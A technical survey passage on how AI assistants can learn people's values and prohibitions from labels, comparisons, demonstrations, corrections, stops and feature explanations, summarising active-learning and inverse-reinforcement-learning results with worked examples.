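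When no hypothesis fits well, the saving is roughly a factor of 1/ν. Until recently, the general guarantees for active learning also contained the disagreement coefficient or something like it, which could cancel the saving. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removed it from the leading term, so every class now has a guaranteed saving proportional to 1/ν. Large savings remain possible when ν is small compared with ε. In that case, the 2006 algorithm of Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford needs only about log(1/ε) labels to learn a spending limit, because it discards a hypothesis only after many labels show that another is better.

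Experiments have found moderate savings in labels. Beygelzimer and colleagues trained a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 5s and matched ordinary training with less than a third of the labels. On five other datasets, a second version of their method used between 40% and 82% of the labels, with similar or better accuracy on most. *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* (Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi, 2025) reports smaller benefits. When labels were scarce, active learning improved results by only 1–4% over random selection, while methods that create altered copies of cases or learn from unlabelled ones improved them by up to 60%. Combining active learning with those methods still improved results further.

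### Letting the learner abstain

The learner can avoid much of this polling if it does not have to decide every case. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, let it abstain and count each abstention as slightly less than half an error, which is the average for a random guess. In the gift example, an assistant could pass purchases between 250 and 437 dollars to the user. Each would count as 0.49 of an error, hardly more than the 48% error rate of the best single limit, and the assistant would no longer need to know which limit is better.

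For a price of 1/2 − p, their algorithm needs on the order of

(dθ/p²) log²(d/(pεδ))

labels, where 1 − δ is the confidence. The guarantee holds whatever the noise and even if the target is outside the class. At a price of 0.49, though, the factor 1/p² is 10,000, so the saving appears only at fine accuracies. At a price of 0.25 the factor is 16. The formula also contains θ, so abstaining does not shorten the search for a small forbidden period. It helps with cases the learner knows are doubtful.

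### Asking which of two cases is better

Comparisons, which developers also use to fit reward functions, can let a learner infer labels that nobody has given. *Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) assumes that a hidden score determines both the user's labels and the user's comparisons. The user accepts a case if its score is high enough and prefers the higher-scoring of two cases.

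Suppose the score is a weighted sum of a plan's cost and duration, so that a straight line separates acceptable plans from unacceptable ones. The user accepts a plan that costs 100 dollars and takes four hours, and prefers one that costs 80 dollars and takes five. Saving 20 dollars for an extra hour therefore improves the score. The same trade always changes a weighted sum by the same amount, so a plan that costs 60 dollars and takes six hours must be acceptable too.

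The algorithm of Kane and colleagues applies this reasoning to a pool of plans. In each round, a person labels 30 random plans and answers at most 30 comparisons, which identify the accepted plan and the refused plan closest to the line. The algorithm then infers every other label that follows from these answers. At least half the time, a round settles half of the remaining plans, so a million plans take about 2,400 answers on average. In the worst case, labels alone take close to a million answers, because when the plans lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest. For a pool of a thousand plans, the estimate is 1,200 answers, which is more than labelling them all would take.

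Kane and colleagues define the inference dimension to find out which other classes allow this. It is the smallest k such that, for any k cases and any target, the learner can infer the label of at least one case from labels and comparisons of the others. It is 3 for spending limits and 5 for rules that separate cases by a line in two dimensions. If k is finite, the learner can label a pool of n cases using on the order of k log k log n answers. If it is infinite, some distributions require on the order of 1/ε answers.

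With three numerical features, the inference dimension is infinite. Kane and colleagues construct a set of n cases in which either all have the same label or one is an exception, and any case could be the exception. Until the learner asks about the exception, every label and comparison is the same as if there were none. Each question covers at most two cases, so the learner may need at least n/2 questions.

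The difficulty disappears if each feature has only a few possible values or if no case lies extremely close to the boundary. For weighted rules over twenty yes/no features, labeling all 1,048,576 actions takes on the order of 20², or 400, answers, multiplied by logarithmic factors. Whether the computation can also be fast was left open.

Comparisons can greatly reduce the number of questions a learner needs to ask. Suppose each action is described by twenty yes-or-no features, its score is a weighted sum of those features, and the user forbids at most one action. For each feature, the learner asks which of two actions that differ only in that feature is better. After these twenty comparisons, it knows the worst possible action, and a single label shows whether that action is forbidden. If it is acceptable, so is every other action. With labels alone, the same check could take over a million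 questions.

But this works only if the forbidden action ranks worst on the same scale that determines the user's everyday preferences. A user may prefer an assistant that shares more information in nearly every situation and still absolutely forbid sharing one secret. Comparisons of everyday actions would then teach the learner to favor sharing, making it less likely to learn the prohibition.

Later work weakened the other conditions. *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019) shows that if the cases come from a distribution that meets some weak requirements, difficult arrangements are extremely unlikely, so comparisons achieve logarithmic rates with any number of features. Kane and colleagues had assumed that people compare even nearly equal cases correctly, but *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) extends the approach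 to answers that are sometimes wrong.

### Choosing cases for human raters

A rare but serious prohibition resembles the short forbidden period, and the number of labels needed to find it depends on what the learner can observe without them. Suppose one action in 200 discloses private data, and each of the other two conditions in the running example holds independently with probability 1/2. Then only one action in 800 meets both conditions and discloses data, so random labelling takes 800 labels on average to reach one. A learner that records disclosure as a feature can search the unlabelled actions for such a case and ask a person about only that one. If none of the learner's hypotheses involves privacy, privacy never makes them disagree, so it never prompts CAL to request a label.

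Developers can therefore choose cases by how much harm a mistake would do rather than by how often they occur. If half of the actions in the pool disclose data, the informative ones make up one in eight instead of one in 800. Sharma's theorem still holds when the labelled cases come from a different distribution than the one used to measure error. To estimate ordinary performance from such a selection, Beygelzimer and colleagues weight each labelled case by the inverse of its probability of being selected for labelling, so a case with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times.

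This requires someone to guess which kinds of cases might be dangerous. Without such a guess, developers would need about 30,000 random cases, all labeled "acceptable", to rule out with 95% confidence a prohibition that applies to one case in 10,000. An active learner may reach the right rule with far fewer labels, but its developers would have no way to know that it had.

A different question can sometimes replace the search. In *Robust Interactive Learning*, Balcan and Hanneke (2011) study asking for an example with a given label, such as "Show me a time when I should not call". One answer locates the forbidden period, and a few more locate its ends. *Active Learning with Simple Questions* (2024) studies questions much like Angluin's subset queries, such as "Are all of these times acceptable?" But Balcan and Hanneke prove that when no hypothesis fits the labels well, asking for examples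 still takes on the order of dν²/ε² queries. Both kinds of question also fail if the user has forgotten the prohibition and says that every time is fine.

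## Feedback about reward functions: demonstrations, comparisons and stops, from 2000

Many values concern whole courses of action, in which a step matters because of what it leads to. People often convey such values by acting on them. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. Stuart Russell posed it in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng gave the first algorithms in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for the behaviour that maximises it. Ng and Russell assumed the observed behaviour was optimal and asked which reward functions would make it so.

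### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

Suppose a user wants to clear out an old file that belongs to a colleague. The user can leave the file, delete it at once, or ask the colleague and then delete it. An assistant watches the user ask and then delete. Let a be the reward for asking, b the reward for deleting after asking, and c the reward for deleting without asking. Leaving the file earns 0, and a reward one step later counts for 90% as much (a discount factor, γ, of 0.9). The user's behaviour is the best available exactly when

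a + 0.9b ≥ c and a + 0.9b ≥ 0.

Very different reward functions meet these conditions:

| Reward function | Asking (a) | Deleting after asking (b) | Deleting without asking (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaped | 0.9 | 0 | −1 |
| Careless | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every course of action equally good. Ng and Russell avoided it by choosing, among the rewards that fit, one that makes the observed actions much better than the next-best ones, with a penalty on large rewards. This is a convention for picking an answer and adds no information about the user.

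The careless reward is more dangerous. It agrees with the user about the best course but ranks the other two in the wrong order. If the colleague is away and can't be asked, an assistant with the careless reward would delete the file, though the user would leave it.

Potential shaping turns the user's own reward into the shaped one. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), the potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Here the potential is 1 once the colleague has been asked and 0 otherwise, so shaping adds 0.9 to the reward for asking and subtracts 1 from the reward for the later deletion. The whole course of action is still worth 0.9. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which behaviour is best. But a learner can still misapply a shaped reward. Suppose it concludes that every act of asking earns 0.9, and it later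 works somewhere that lets it ask repeatedly. Asking forever would then be worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, ten times as much as finishing the job.

### What unlimited feedback would settle

A reward function is identifiable from a kind of feedback if an unlimited amount of that feedback would single it out. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what each common kind of feedback leaves undetermined about the reward function. They treat a kind of feedback as a function f that turns a reward function into data. If f(R1) = f(R2), no amount of that data can distinguish R1 from R2. This ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if R1 and R2 lead to the same result for that purpose, such as the same best behaviour.

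A flawless demonstrator reveals only which actions are best in each state, so every reward function with the same best actions remains possible. (The zero reward drops out if the learner knows that the demonstrator uses every equally good action from time to time, because under that reward the user would sometimes delete without asking.)

A demonstrator whose mistakes follow a regular pattern reveals more in the long run. In the usual model, Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total reward that follows from it and β measures how reliably the person picks better options. A person with a β of 0 chooses at random, while one with an infinite β always chooses perfectly. With β = 1, the user in the example asks first 64% of the time, leaves the file 26% of the time and deletes without asking 10% of the time. From the ratio of 26 to 10,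 the learner can infer that leaving the file is one unit better than deleting it without asking, which rules out the careless reward. The learner has to know β to infer this, since a person with half the rewards and twice the β would behave identically.

Two ambiguities remain even then. One is potential shaping, which changes the value of every option in a state by the same amount. The other is what Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Suppose a payment is equally likely to reach the right account or a wrong one, and the user values these outcomes at +10 and −10. A learned reward function that gives 0 to both has the same average and predicts the same choices. If a fault later sends 90% of payments to the wrong account, the true average falls to −8, but the learned average stays at 0.

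Comparisons can remove this ambiguity because the learner can ask directly about a correct payment and a misdirected one. If a person's answers have the same kind of noise, the log-odds that they prefer one course of action to another are β times the difference in total reward. If they can compare fragments of any length, including single steps, these differences determine the reward of every possible step. If they compare only complete courses from the usual starting points, their answers can't rule out potential shaping that gives all the starting points the same potential. If they never make mistakes, their answers reveal the order of the options but not how much their rewards differ.

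Shaping and redistribution do no harm when the assistant acts in the environment where the feedback came from, so trying to identify the reward exactly would waste the user's time. The payment example shows why this changes when the assistant moves to a new environment.

### Choosing the task

A learner can also reduce ambiguity by choosing the situation in which the person acts. Kareem Amin, Nan Jiang and Satinder Singh studied this in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). In their model, a person has background values that stay the same across many tasks, and each task adds its own reward, which the learner knows. The learner acts on the person's behalf. Whenever its behaviour falls more than ε short of the best possible, the person is surprised and demonstrates what to do. The aim is to need few demonstrations.

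If the learner can design the tasks, it can run a binary search on every state at once. In each state, it offers a choice between staying there and moving to a fixed reference state, and adds a known bonus or penalty for staying. The demonstration shows, for each state, whether its value relative to the reference state is above or below a known threshold, and the next task halves the remaining range. The number of demonstrations needed for precision ε grows only with log(1/ε), however many states there are. If the relative values lie between −1 and 1, eleven demonstrations locate each of them within a range of 0.001. Only a constant added to the reward of every state remains unknown.

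This is consistent with the counting bound on answers. A demonstration in this model specifies what the person would do in every state, so with 1,000 states it carries up to 1,000 bits. A human teacher would have to make 1,000 decisions to provide it, many of them in artificial situations.

An assistant usually can't choose its tasks, and Amin, Jiang and Singh also consider the case where an adversary chooses them. The background values are a weighted sum of d features. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains all the weights still possible and acts on the weights at its centre. When the person demonstrates something better, the demonstration gives a linear inequality that the centre doesn't satisfy. This rules out at least half of the ellipsoid, and the learner fits a smaller one around the rest. It makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, and no learner can guarantee fewer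 than the order of d log(1/ε). For 20 features and an ε of 0.01, these bounds are about 3,000 and 90, ignoring constants. When the mistakes stop, the learner may still not know some of the weights, if those weights have never affected a task.

### Demonstrators who teach

All of this assumes that the demonstrator simply does the task well. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled the interaction as a game in which a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person knows. They proved that the person's best strategy is not always to perform the task as well as possible.

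In one of their examples, a person makes two office supplies and a robot then makes many more. The person can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and the robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a person who considers only the value of their own items makes two staples. The robot infers that the person prefers staples and makes 90, for a total value of 46.9. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot infers that the person values them about equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. The person's own items are worth 0.02 less, but the total is about 4 higher. When the person takes the robot's inference into account and the robot interprets the choice accordingly, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between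 about 0.45 and 0.55.

The same difference appears with the three-condition rule. If a user demonstrates acceptable actions whose irrelevant features vary at random, ten demonstrations teach the learner as much as about eighty labelled cases chosen at random. But a user who is only performing has no reason to vary those features. If they always repeat one favourite action, the strike-out learner never drops any of the seventeen spurious requirements. A user who is teaching would deliberately reverse the irrelevant features in a second demonstration, and the learner would need no more than those two.

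### One formula for many kinds of feedback

By 2020, researchers had also learned rewards from comparisons, physical corrections, off switches and several other signals, each with its own method. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one model covers most of them. The person chooses an option c* from a set C. The set may be explicit, like the two courses in a comparison, or implicit, like everything the person could have demonstrated. A grounding function ψ turns each option into a course of action, or a distribution over courses, whose reward r the learner can calculate. For a single course, the probability of the choice is

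P(c* | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c*))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c))),

where the sum runs over all options c in C.

To see what a fully rational choice implies, divide the top and bottom by exp(β r(ψ(c*))). The probability becomes

1 / (1 + Σ exp(β [r(ψ(c)) − r(ψ(c*))])),

with the sum now over the other options. If any of them has a higher reward than c*, its term grows without limit as β rises, and the probability falls to zero. So a fully rational choice tells the learner that r(ψ(c*)) ≥ r(ψ(c)) for every c in C.

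Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(x) = w·F(x), where F(x) lists how much of each feature a course x contains and w is the vector of unknown weights. Each inequality is then linear in w. In the table, x is the course that the person's choice stands for, and a bar over F means that F is averaged over several courses.

| Feedback | Options | Constraint on the weights |
|---|---|---|
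| Comparison | Two courses, x and y | w·(F(x) − F(y)) ≥ 0 |
| Demonstration | Every course the person could have shown | w·(F(x) − F(y)) ≥ 0 for every other course y |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | w·(F(x) − F(y)) ≥ 0 for every y that another push would have produced |
| Improvement | The robot's course y and an edited version x | w·(F(x) − F(y)) ≥ 0 |
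| Stop | Halting the robot (x) or letting it continue (y) | w·(F(x) − F(y)) ≥ 0 |
| Reward or punishment | Approving or disapproving of the robot's course | If rewarded, w·(F(robot's course) − F(expected course)) ≥ 0; if punished, the reverse |
| Instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | w·(F̄(courses that fit the words) − F̄(courses that fit other words)) ≥ 0 |
| Hand-written reward | Every reward function the designer might have written | w·(F̄(behaviour it produces in training) − F̄(behaviour another would produce)) ≥ 0 |
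| State of the surroundings | Every state people might have left behind | w·(F̄(histories that lead to this state) − F̄(histories that lead to another)) ≥ 0 |

The last row covers evidence that nobody meant to give. If a carpet on the shortest route is spotless, people have probably been walking around it, and a robot should walk around it too.

A demonstration yields an inequality for every alternative the person could have chosen, while a comparison yields only one. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room that has a rug in it. Comparing a path over the rug with a path around it shows that the rug is bad, but not whether the goal is good, because both paths end there. A demonstration of the path around the rug also shows that reaching the goal is good, since the person could have stopped short of it.

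The advantage depends on the learner being right about the implicit set. If the user did not know about a quieter route, the demonstration is not evidence against it. A comparison avoids this problem by showing the user both options.

The model gives a probability for every kind of feedback, so a learner can combine different kinds by multiplying the probabilities. It can also calculate which kind to ask for to learn the most. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the best choice early and comparisons became better later.

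The three-condition rule shows why. If the user is noisy (β = 1) and the learner knows only that exactly three features matter, a demonstration carries about 0.12 bits on average. The best comparison carries only 0.04, because at most a quarter of the possible rules distinguish between the two actions. Once the learner has narrowed the rules down to two that differ only over private data, it can ask the user to compare two reversible actions that the user has agreed to, only one of which discloses data. That comparison carries about 0.04 bits and a demonstration only 0.02, because the user will often demonstrate something irrelevant to the remaining question.

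### Few queries and many

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how fast demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stops narrow down the reward weights when the person is fully rational. They used a small grid world with two features, so the weights that fit the feedback form a wedge of a disc. The wedge's share of the disc measures the remaining ambiguity. For each kind of feedback, they drew random sets of queries 100 times.

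With five queries of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest wedge, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops. Even one demonstration left only a thin wedge. The order stayed the same at every budget up to 20 queries, although comparisons did almost as well as demonstrations by 15. Corrections and stops stopped narrowing the wedge much earlier, while it was still wide.

With unlimited feedback, the order changes to comparisons, corrections, demonstrations and then stops. Larian and colleagues prove that comparisons come first. Every constraint from a demonstration ranks the best course from some starting point above another from the same point, and comparing those two courses directly gives the same constraint. But demonstrations never rank two inferior courses against each other, such as deleting the file without asking and leaving it alone. Corrections can rank inferior courses,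 but only ones with the same starting point. A stop compares halting with continuing along one course, so it can involve only the features on that course. The proof requires the environment to contain at least one ranking that the weaker feedback does not already imply.

This result is nearly true by definition, because the model lets people compare any two courses of action, which makes the other kinds of feedback special cases of comparison. The result describes what comparisons can eventually reveal, but not how many queries they need to overtake demonstrations. In the experiment, that number was more than 20.

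### Why one environment is not enough

Larian and colleagues also prove that a single environment can leave an ambiguity that no further feedback there will remove. Suppose an assistant learns in an office system that contains no private data, so its options differ in speed but all disclose nothing. The user's weights are +1 for each unit of speed and −5 for each disclosure. Every constraint the user can give compares two options with zero disclosures, so the weight on disclosure has no effect. The weights (+1, +1) therefore satisfy all the same constraints as (+1, −5).

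The assistant then moves to a system that holds customer records, where one option is one unit faster than another but discloses a record. The faster option is worse by 4 under the user's weights but better by 2 under the learned weights.

The general proof follows the same steps. Each pair of courses possible in an environment has a difference in features. If the second environment allows a difference that no combination of the first environment's differences can produce, some direction u is at right angles to every difference in the first environment but not to this one. Adding a multiple of u to the true weights changes no answer in the first environment, but a large enough multiple reverses an answer in the second.

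To see how common this is, Larian and colleagues sampled 200 layouts of a six-cell grid and computed which weights fit every optimal demonstration in each. The region of fitting weights was a thin wedge in some layouts and much larger in others. The theorem covers only feedback about courses that can occur in the environment. A user could still answer a question about customer records that the office system does not hold, if someone thought to ask it.

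### Selecting environments by set cover

Their remedy is to teach in several carefully chosen environments. The method extends one from *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Daniel Brown, a co-author of the 2026 paper, and Scott Niekum. Brown and Niekum listed the constraints that make a policy optimal in one environment, then greedily picked demonstrations until they covered the whole list. Goldman and Kearns had analysed this set-cover approach for labelled examples.

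The new method, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching, first lists every distinct constraint that any available feedback could produce in any training environment. It then repeatedly selects the environment that can produce the most constraints not yet covered, until the selected environments cover them all. Finally, it chooses individual pieces of feedback from those environments by the same rule.

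Larian and colleagues tested the method on two sets of 50 simulated layouts, one a plain grid and the other a grid with lava, where touching lava had a weight of −8. In each of ten runs, they set aside ten layouts and measured the regret of the learned reward on them. The method left no regret on the plain grid with any kind of feedback, and almost none on the lava grid. The same number of queries spread at random over the training layouts left more regret in every case. The table gives the number of layouts each approach used, averaged over the two sets.

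| Feedback | Layouts used by set cover | Layouts used at random |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| Comparisons | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| Stops | 8.9 | 11.0 |

The numbers of layouts differ only modestly, so most of the improvement must come from which layouts and queries the method picks. Stops were the weakest feedback even with careful selection. On one set of 50 lava layouts, average regret was 0.188 with stops and zero with each of the other three kinds of feedback. But with random queries, stops did better than comparisons on the lava grid. The most important thing to learn there is to avoid the lava, and a person stops the robot when it is about to enter it, whereas two random courses rarely differ in whether they touch it.

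The teacher in these experiments is a program that has access to the true weights, lists every possible constraint and never errs. A person who knew the weights that well could state them directly instead of teaching by example. The results are therefore better evidence that varying the environments helps than of how much feedback a real user would save.

### When people choose badly

Whether demonstrations are more informative than comparisons also depends on how reliably people choose. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, computed the information in the best available demonstration, comparison and stop for simulated people in a grid with four colours of tile. They used the same β for all three types of feedback. Demonstrations carried the most information when β was high, but comparisons did when it was low.

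A demonstrator chooses from all the available actions, many of them poor. In the running example, one action in eight is acceptable. A user with β = 1 who chooses freely picks an acceptable action only 28% of the time, because the unacceptable ones are so numerous. If the learner offers one acceptable and one unacceptable action, the same user picks the acceptable one 73% of the time. With β = 5, the figures are 95% and 99%, so the larger choice makes demonstrations only slightly less reliable.

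Ghosal and colleagues also constructed a simple case to find out what determines whether demonstrations or comparisons are more informative. The reward depends on one of N separate issues, and the learner doesn't know which issue it is or which side the person takes. Each issue has two extreme options that reveal a lot and many cautious ones that reveal little. A noisy demonstrator often picks a cautious option. A comparison can present just the two extreme ones, but it has only a 1/N chance of concerning the right issue. Comparisons are better at every β when there is only one issue. With more issues, the better type of feedback can depend on β, and in the case they plotted it switched sharply near β = 1.

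The common approach of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons can fail when demonstrating is difficult. Someone steering a robot arm with a joystick may have a much lower β than the same person choosing between two videos. A learner that assumes one value for both will ask for the wrong kind of feedback and then give it too much weight. If the person picks an option that is worse than the best by g, the learner gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−βg) under the true reward, so assuming too high a β can make it discard the true reward after a single mistake. Underestimating β is safer, since it mostly leaves the learner less certain than it could be.

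A small study with seven people supports this. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known reward functions, through an interface that made the demonstrations hard to control. Estimating β from the person's feedback on the other four reward functions, rather than assuming β = 1, improved learning from demonstrations. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the learner chose which kind of feedback to request. Giving users a known set of values to practise on would be harder in practice.

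### Six kinds of feedback in larger simulations

These results come from small grids where the learner can consider every candidate reward. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) used neural networks to compare six kinds of feedback in ten standard environments: six in which simulated bodies learn to move, one with a robot arm, and three that involve driving.

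The feedback was simulated too. For each environment, Metz and colleagues took 10,000 stretches of behaviour, up to 50 steps long, from agents at different stages of training. They generated ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations by an expert agent, and corrections in which the expert did better from the same starting point. They also grouped similar situations into 10,000 clusters and generated descriptions, which give a cluster's average reward, and preferences between clusters. A network learned a reward function from each kind of feedback, and a new agent trained on that reward. They repeated this with five sets of feedback.

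In three environments, some kinds of feedback produced agents as good as the expert. In others, such as a swimmer and a four-legged "ant", the agents did much worse than agents trained on the true reward. Descriptions and preferences between clusters generally gave the best results, though demonstrations were best for the swimmer. In many cases, another kind of feedback matched or beat comparisons, the usual choice for training language models.

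Agents could perform well even when the learned reward did not resemble the true one. Demonstrations and corrections produced rewards that correlated less with the true reward than those from other kinds of feedback, yet agents for a simulated human body came close to the expert on rewards with low correlation. Agents for the ant performed poorly despite high correlation. Potential shaping shows how an agent can do well on a reward with low correlation, since a shaped reward may look quite unlike the original and still favour the same behaviour. An agent can do badly on a reward with high correlation because it learns to reach the situations where that reward is too high.

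When Metz and colleagues added errors to the feedback, rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward than rewards learned from descriptions did. Moderate noise sometimes improved the agents trained on corrections, possibly because it stopped the network from giving too much weight to pairs whose two options were almost equally good.

Combining all six kinds of feedback did not reliably help. Metz and colleagues averaged the six learned rewards, either equally or with more weight on those whose predictions had lower estimated uncertainty. For a running "cheetah", the combination matched the best single kind and clearly beat the average performance of the six kinds used separately. For a two-legged walker, it did no better than that average, and sometimes worse. Averaging lets poor rewards make the combined reward worse, and weighting by uncertainty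 may not prevent this because a network's estimated uncertainty can be low even when its prediction is wrong. Early tests suggested that combining a few selected kinds works better than combining all of them.

Using the same number of items for each type of feedback did not make the test fair. A comparison conveys at most one bit and a rating at most 3.3 bits, whereas a description gives the exact average true reward of a cluster, and almost no one could supply 10,000 of those. Demonstrations were at a disadvantage because the network learned only that each one was better than a stretch of random behaviour, which is just one of the many inequalities a demonstration implies. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how many demonstrations a person would need to give, but it does show that comparisons have no general advantage when feedback is plentiful.

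### The moment a person steps in

Corrections from real people contain information that the formula for a single choice leaves out. When someone takes over from a robot, the new path shows what they prefer, and the timing shows when the old path stopped being acceptable. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) used both, with data from 876 corrections that 120 people made while a robot arm picked up and placed objects.

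Wang converts each correction into two sets of comparisons. The first ranks each point on the corrected path above the matching point on the path the robot had planned. The second covers the time before the person stepped in and ranks each moment above the next, on the assumption that the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse. A single correction therefore yields dozens of comparisons without extra effort from the user, though they overlap heavily and depend on that assumption. A version that assumed the behaviour first improved and then deteriorated worked less well.

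Nobody can observe the true values of these 120 people, so Wang tested the learned values on two tasks instead. The first was to infer where the person wanted the object to go. Its score is the distance between the predicted distribution of places and one centred on the real goal, so lower is better. The second was to predict how many seconds remained before the person would step in. The figures are averages over 30 runs from the model-selection stage.

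| Source of comparisons | Error in inferring the goal | Error in predicting the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| The corrected path, point by point | 0.07 | 1.18 seconds |
| The corrected path as a whole | 0.70 | 1.12 seconds |
| The decline before the intervention | 0.16 | 0.94 seconds |

The way people corrected the robot was more useful for inferring the goal, while the timing of their corrections was more useful for predicting the next intervention. A model that used both sources did well on each task, but its results did not differ significantly from those of a model that used only the better source. It also worked for people whose corrections were not in its training data.

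Every case in the data ended in a correction, so the second test measures whether a model can tell when someone will step in, but not whether they will. The models also learned from examples in which the goal was known, and no robot acted on the learned values. When Wang restricted the values to a weighted sum of features, the form the theorems cover, the error in inferring the goal from the corrected path, point by point, rose from 0.07 to 1.57. The constraints in this section are easy to analyse because they are linear in the weights, but real corrections may fit such a model poorly unless someone has first found the right features.

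## Corrections and explanations that name a feature, from 2017

A physical correction shows a robot a better path but not what was wrong with its own. People can often be more specific with little extra effort, by pointing to the faulty step in a plan or naming the feature that makes the step unacceptable.

### Fixing one part of an answer

Dasgupta and Luby (2017), in *Learning from partial correction*, consider a learner that shows an expert an answer with c parts. The expert either accepts the whole answer or corrects one wrong part. In their main example, a biologist helps build a classification tree for many species. The full tree is too big to check, so the learner picks six species at random and shows how its current tree arranges them. The biologist might reply that the dolphin and the whale belong in a group that excludes the zebra. Each such correction concerns three species, and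 six species contain 20 sets of three, so c is 20.

This avoids the main difficulty with equivalence queries, since the expert judges only a small sample of the hypothesis. But it breaks the assumption behind the PAC bounds that the labelled cases are a random sample, because the expert corrects only parts that the current hypothesis gets wrong and may choose among them in any way.

The choice of which mistake to correct can greatly affect how many corrections are needed. Suppose a user would allow any purchase up to 1,000 dollars, but the assistant starts by refusing everything. Each round, it shows the same list of ten purchases, priced from 100 to 1,000 dollars in steps of 100, and after each correction it raises its limit to the amount the user just approved. A user who always corrects the most glaring mistake will object first to the refusal of the 100-dollar purchase, then to the 200-dollar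 one, and so on for ten rounds, while a user who starts with the 1,000-dollar purchase needs only one round.

Dasgupta and Luby prove that the learner succeeds whatever the expert chooses to fix, as long as it always uses a hypothesis that fits the feedback so far. With probability at least 1 − δ, it reaches a hypothesis that gets whole answers wrong at most a fraction ε of the time within

2c(1 + (2/ε) ln(|C|/δ))

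rounds. After half as many rounds, every hypothesis that still fits is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the individual parts. The factor c appears because the learner never repeats a corrected error. An unhelpful expert can put off the most informative correction to an answer only until the other c − 1 parts have had their turn.

For plans of ten actions and the running example's 3.5 billion rules, the bound is about 50,000 rounds for 1% error on individual actions, twenty times the 2,500 random labels. The bound is this high because it allows for the worst possible expert, and for some classes the factor c is unavoidable. Ordinary experts may do much better. In a version of the spending-limit example where the learner draws the purchases independently and already has a small error, one correction is worth about c random labels, whichever mistake the expert fixes.

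A learner that changed its hypothesis after every correction would be hard to test, so Dasgupta and Luby give a variant that keeps each hypothesis long enough to test whether it is good. This variant changes its hypothesis at most 4c times, or 40 for the ten-action plans.

### Naming the difference

Someone who tells an assistant that they liked a film might add that they really like John Hurt. The remark takes no extra effort, and it can be far more useful for choosing the next film than knowing only that they liked this one. In 2018, *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, by Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, precisely defined a form of feedback based on one type of remark like this.

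Suppose the learner sees a picture of a zebra. It predicts "horse" and, as its reason, shows a picture of a horse that it saw earlier. The teacher replies that the animal is a zebra and names stripes as a feature that it has and the horse lacks. If the prediction had been right, the teacher would have said nothing. Other animals have stripes too, but the teacher only has to find a difference between two cases, which is easier than finding a feature that defines a whole category.

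Proofs in this theory require an assumption about which differences the teacher names. In the component model, the cases fall into m groups that the learner doesn't know. All the cases in a group have the same label, and for any two groups with different labels, some single feature is true of every case in one and no case in the other. The teacher names such a feature. If the learner mistakes a seahorse for a mammal because it resembles a horse, the teacher can answer "lives in water". Some mammals also live in water, but the feature separates the seahorse's group from the group of land mammals.

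The learner keeps a list of rules. Each rule belongs to an earlier example and lists the features a new case must have to get the same label. When a rule leads to a mistake, the learner adds the opposite of the feature the teacher named to that rule, so the rule for "horse" now requires "no stripes". When no rule applies, the learner uses a default label, and if that is wrong, it starts a new rule with the named feature.

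This learner makes at most m² mistakes over its lifetime. Every mistake adds one feature to some rule, so the number of mistakes can't exceed the total number of features in the rules. No two rules belong to the same group, so there are at most m rules. Each rule starts with one feature, and each further feature permanently excludes at least one more group, so no rule has more than m features. The bound doesn't depend on the number of available features, which can even be infinite. If the teacher uses only k different features, the bound falls to km.

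Explanations also remove a computational obstacle, because the teacher supplies the relevant features that a learner would otherwise have to search for. No known algorithm efficiently learns DNF formulas, which list alternative sets of conditions, from labels alone. With this kind of feedback, a variant of the method learns them quickly, making at most m(k + 1) mistakes on a formula with m alternatives of k features each.

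The 2018 paper offers little experimental evidence. Dasgupta and colleagues ran the method on a dataset of 101 animals with 21 yes/no features and seven classes. In the run they describe, it made 14 mistakes before it classified every animal correctly. A program played the teacher and chose which distinguishing feature to name at random, so the run doesn't show how well people would teach this way.

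### Three explained mistakes

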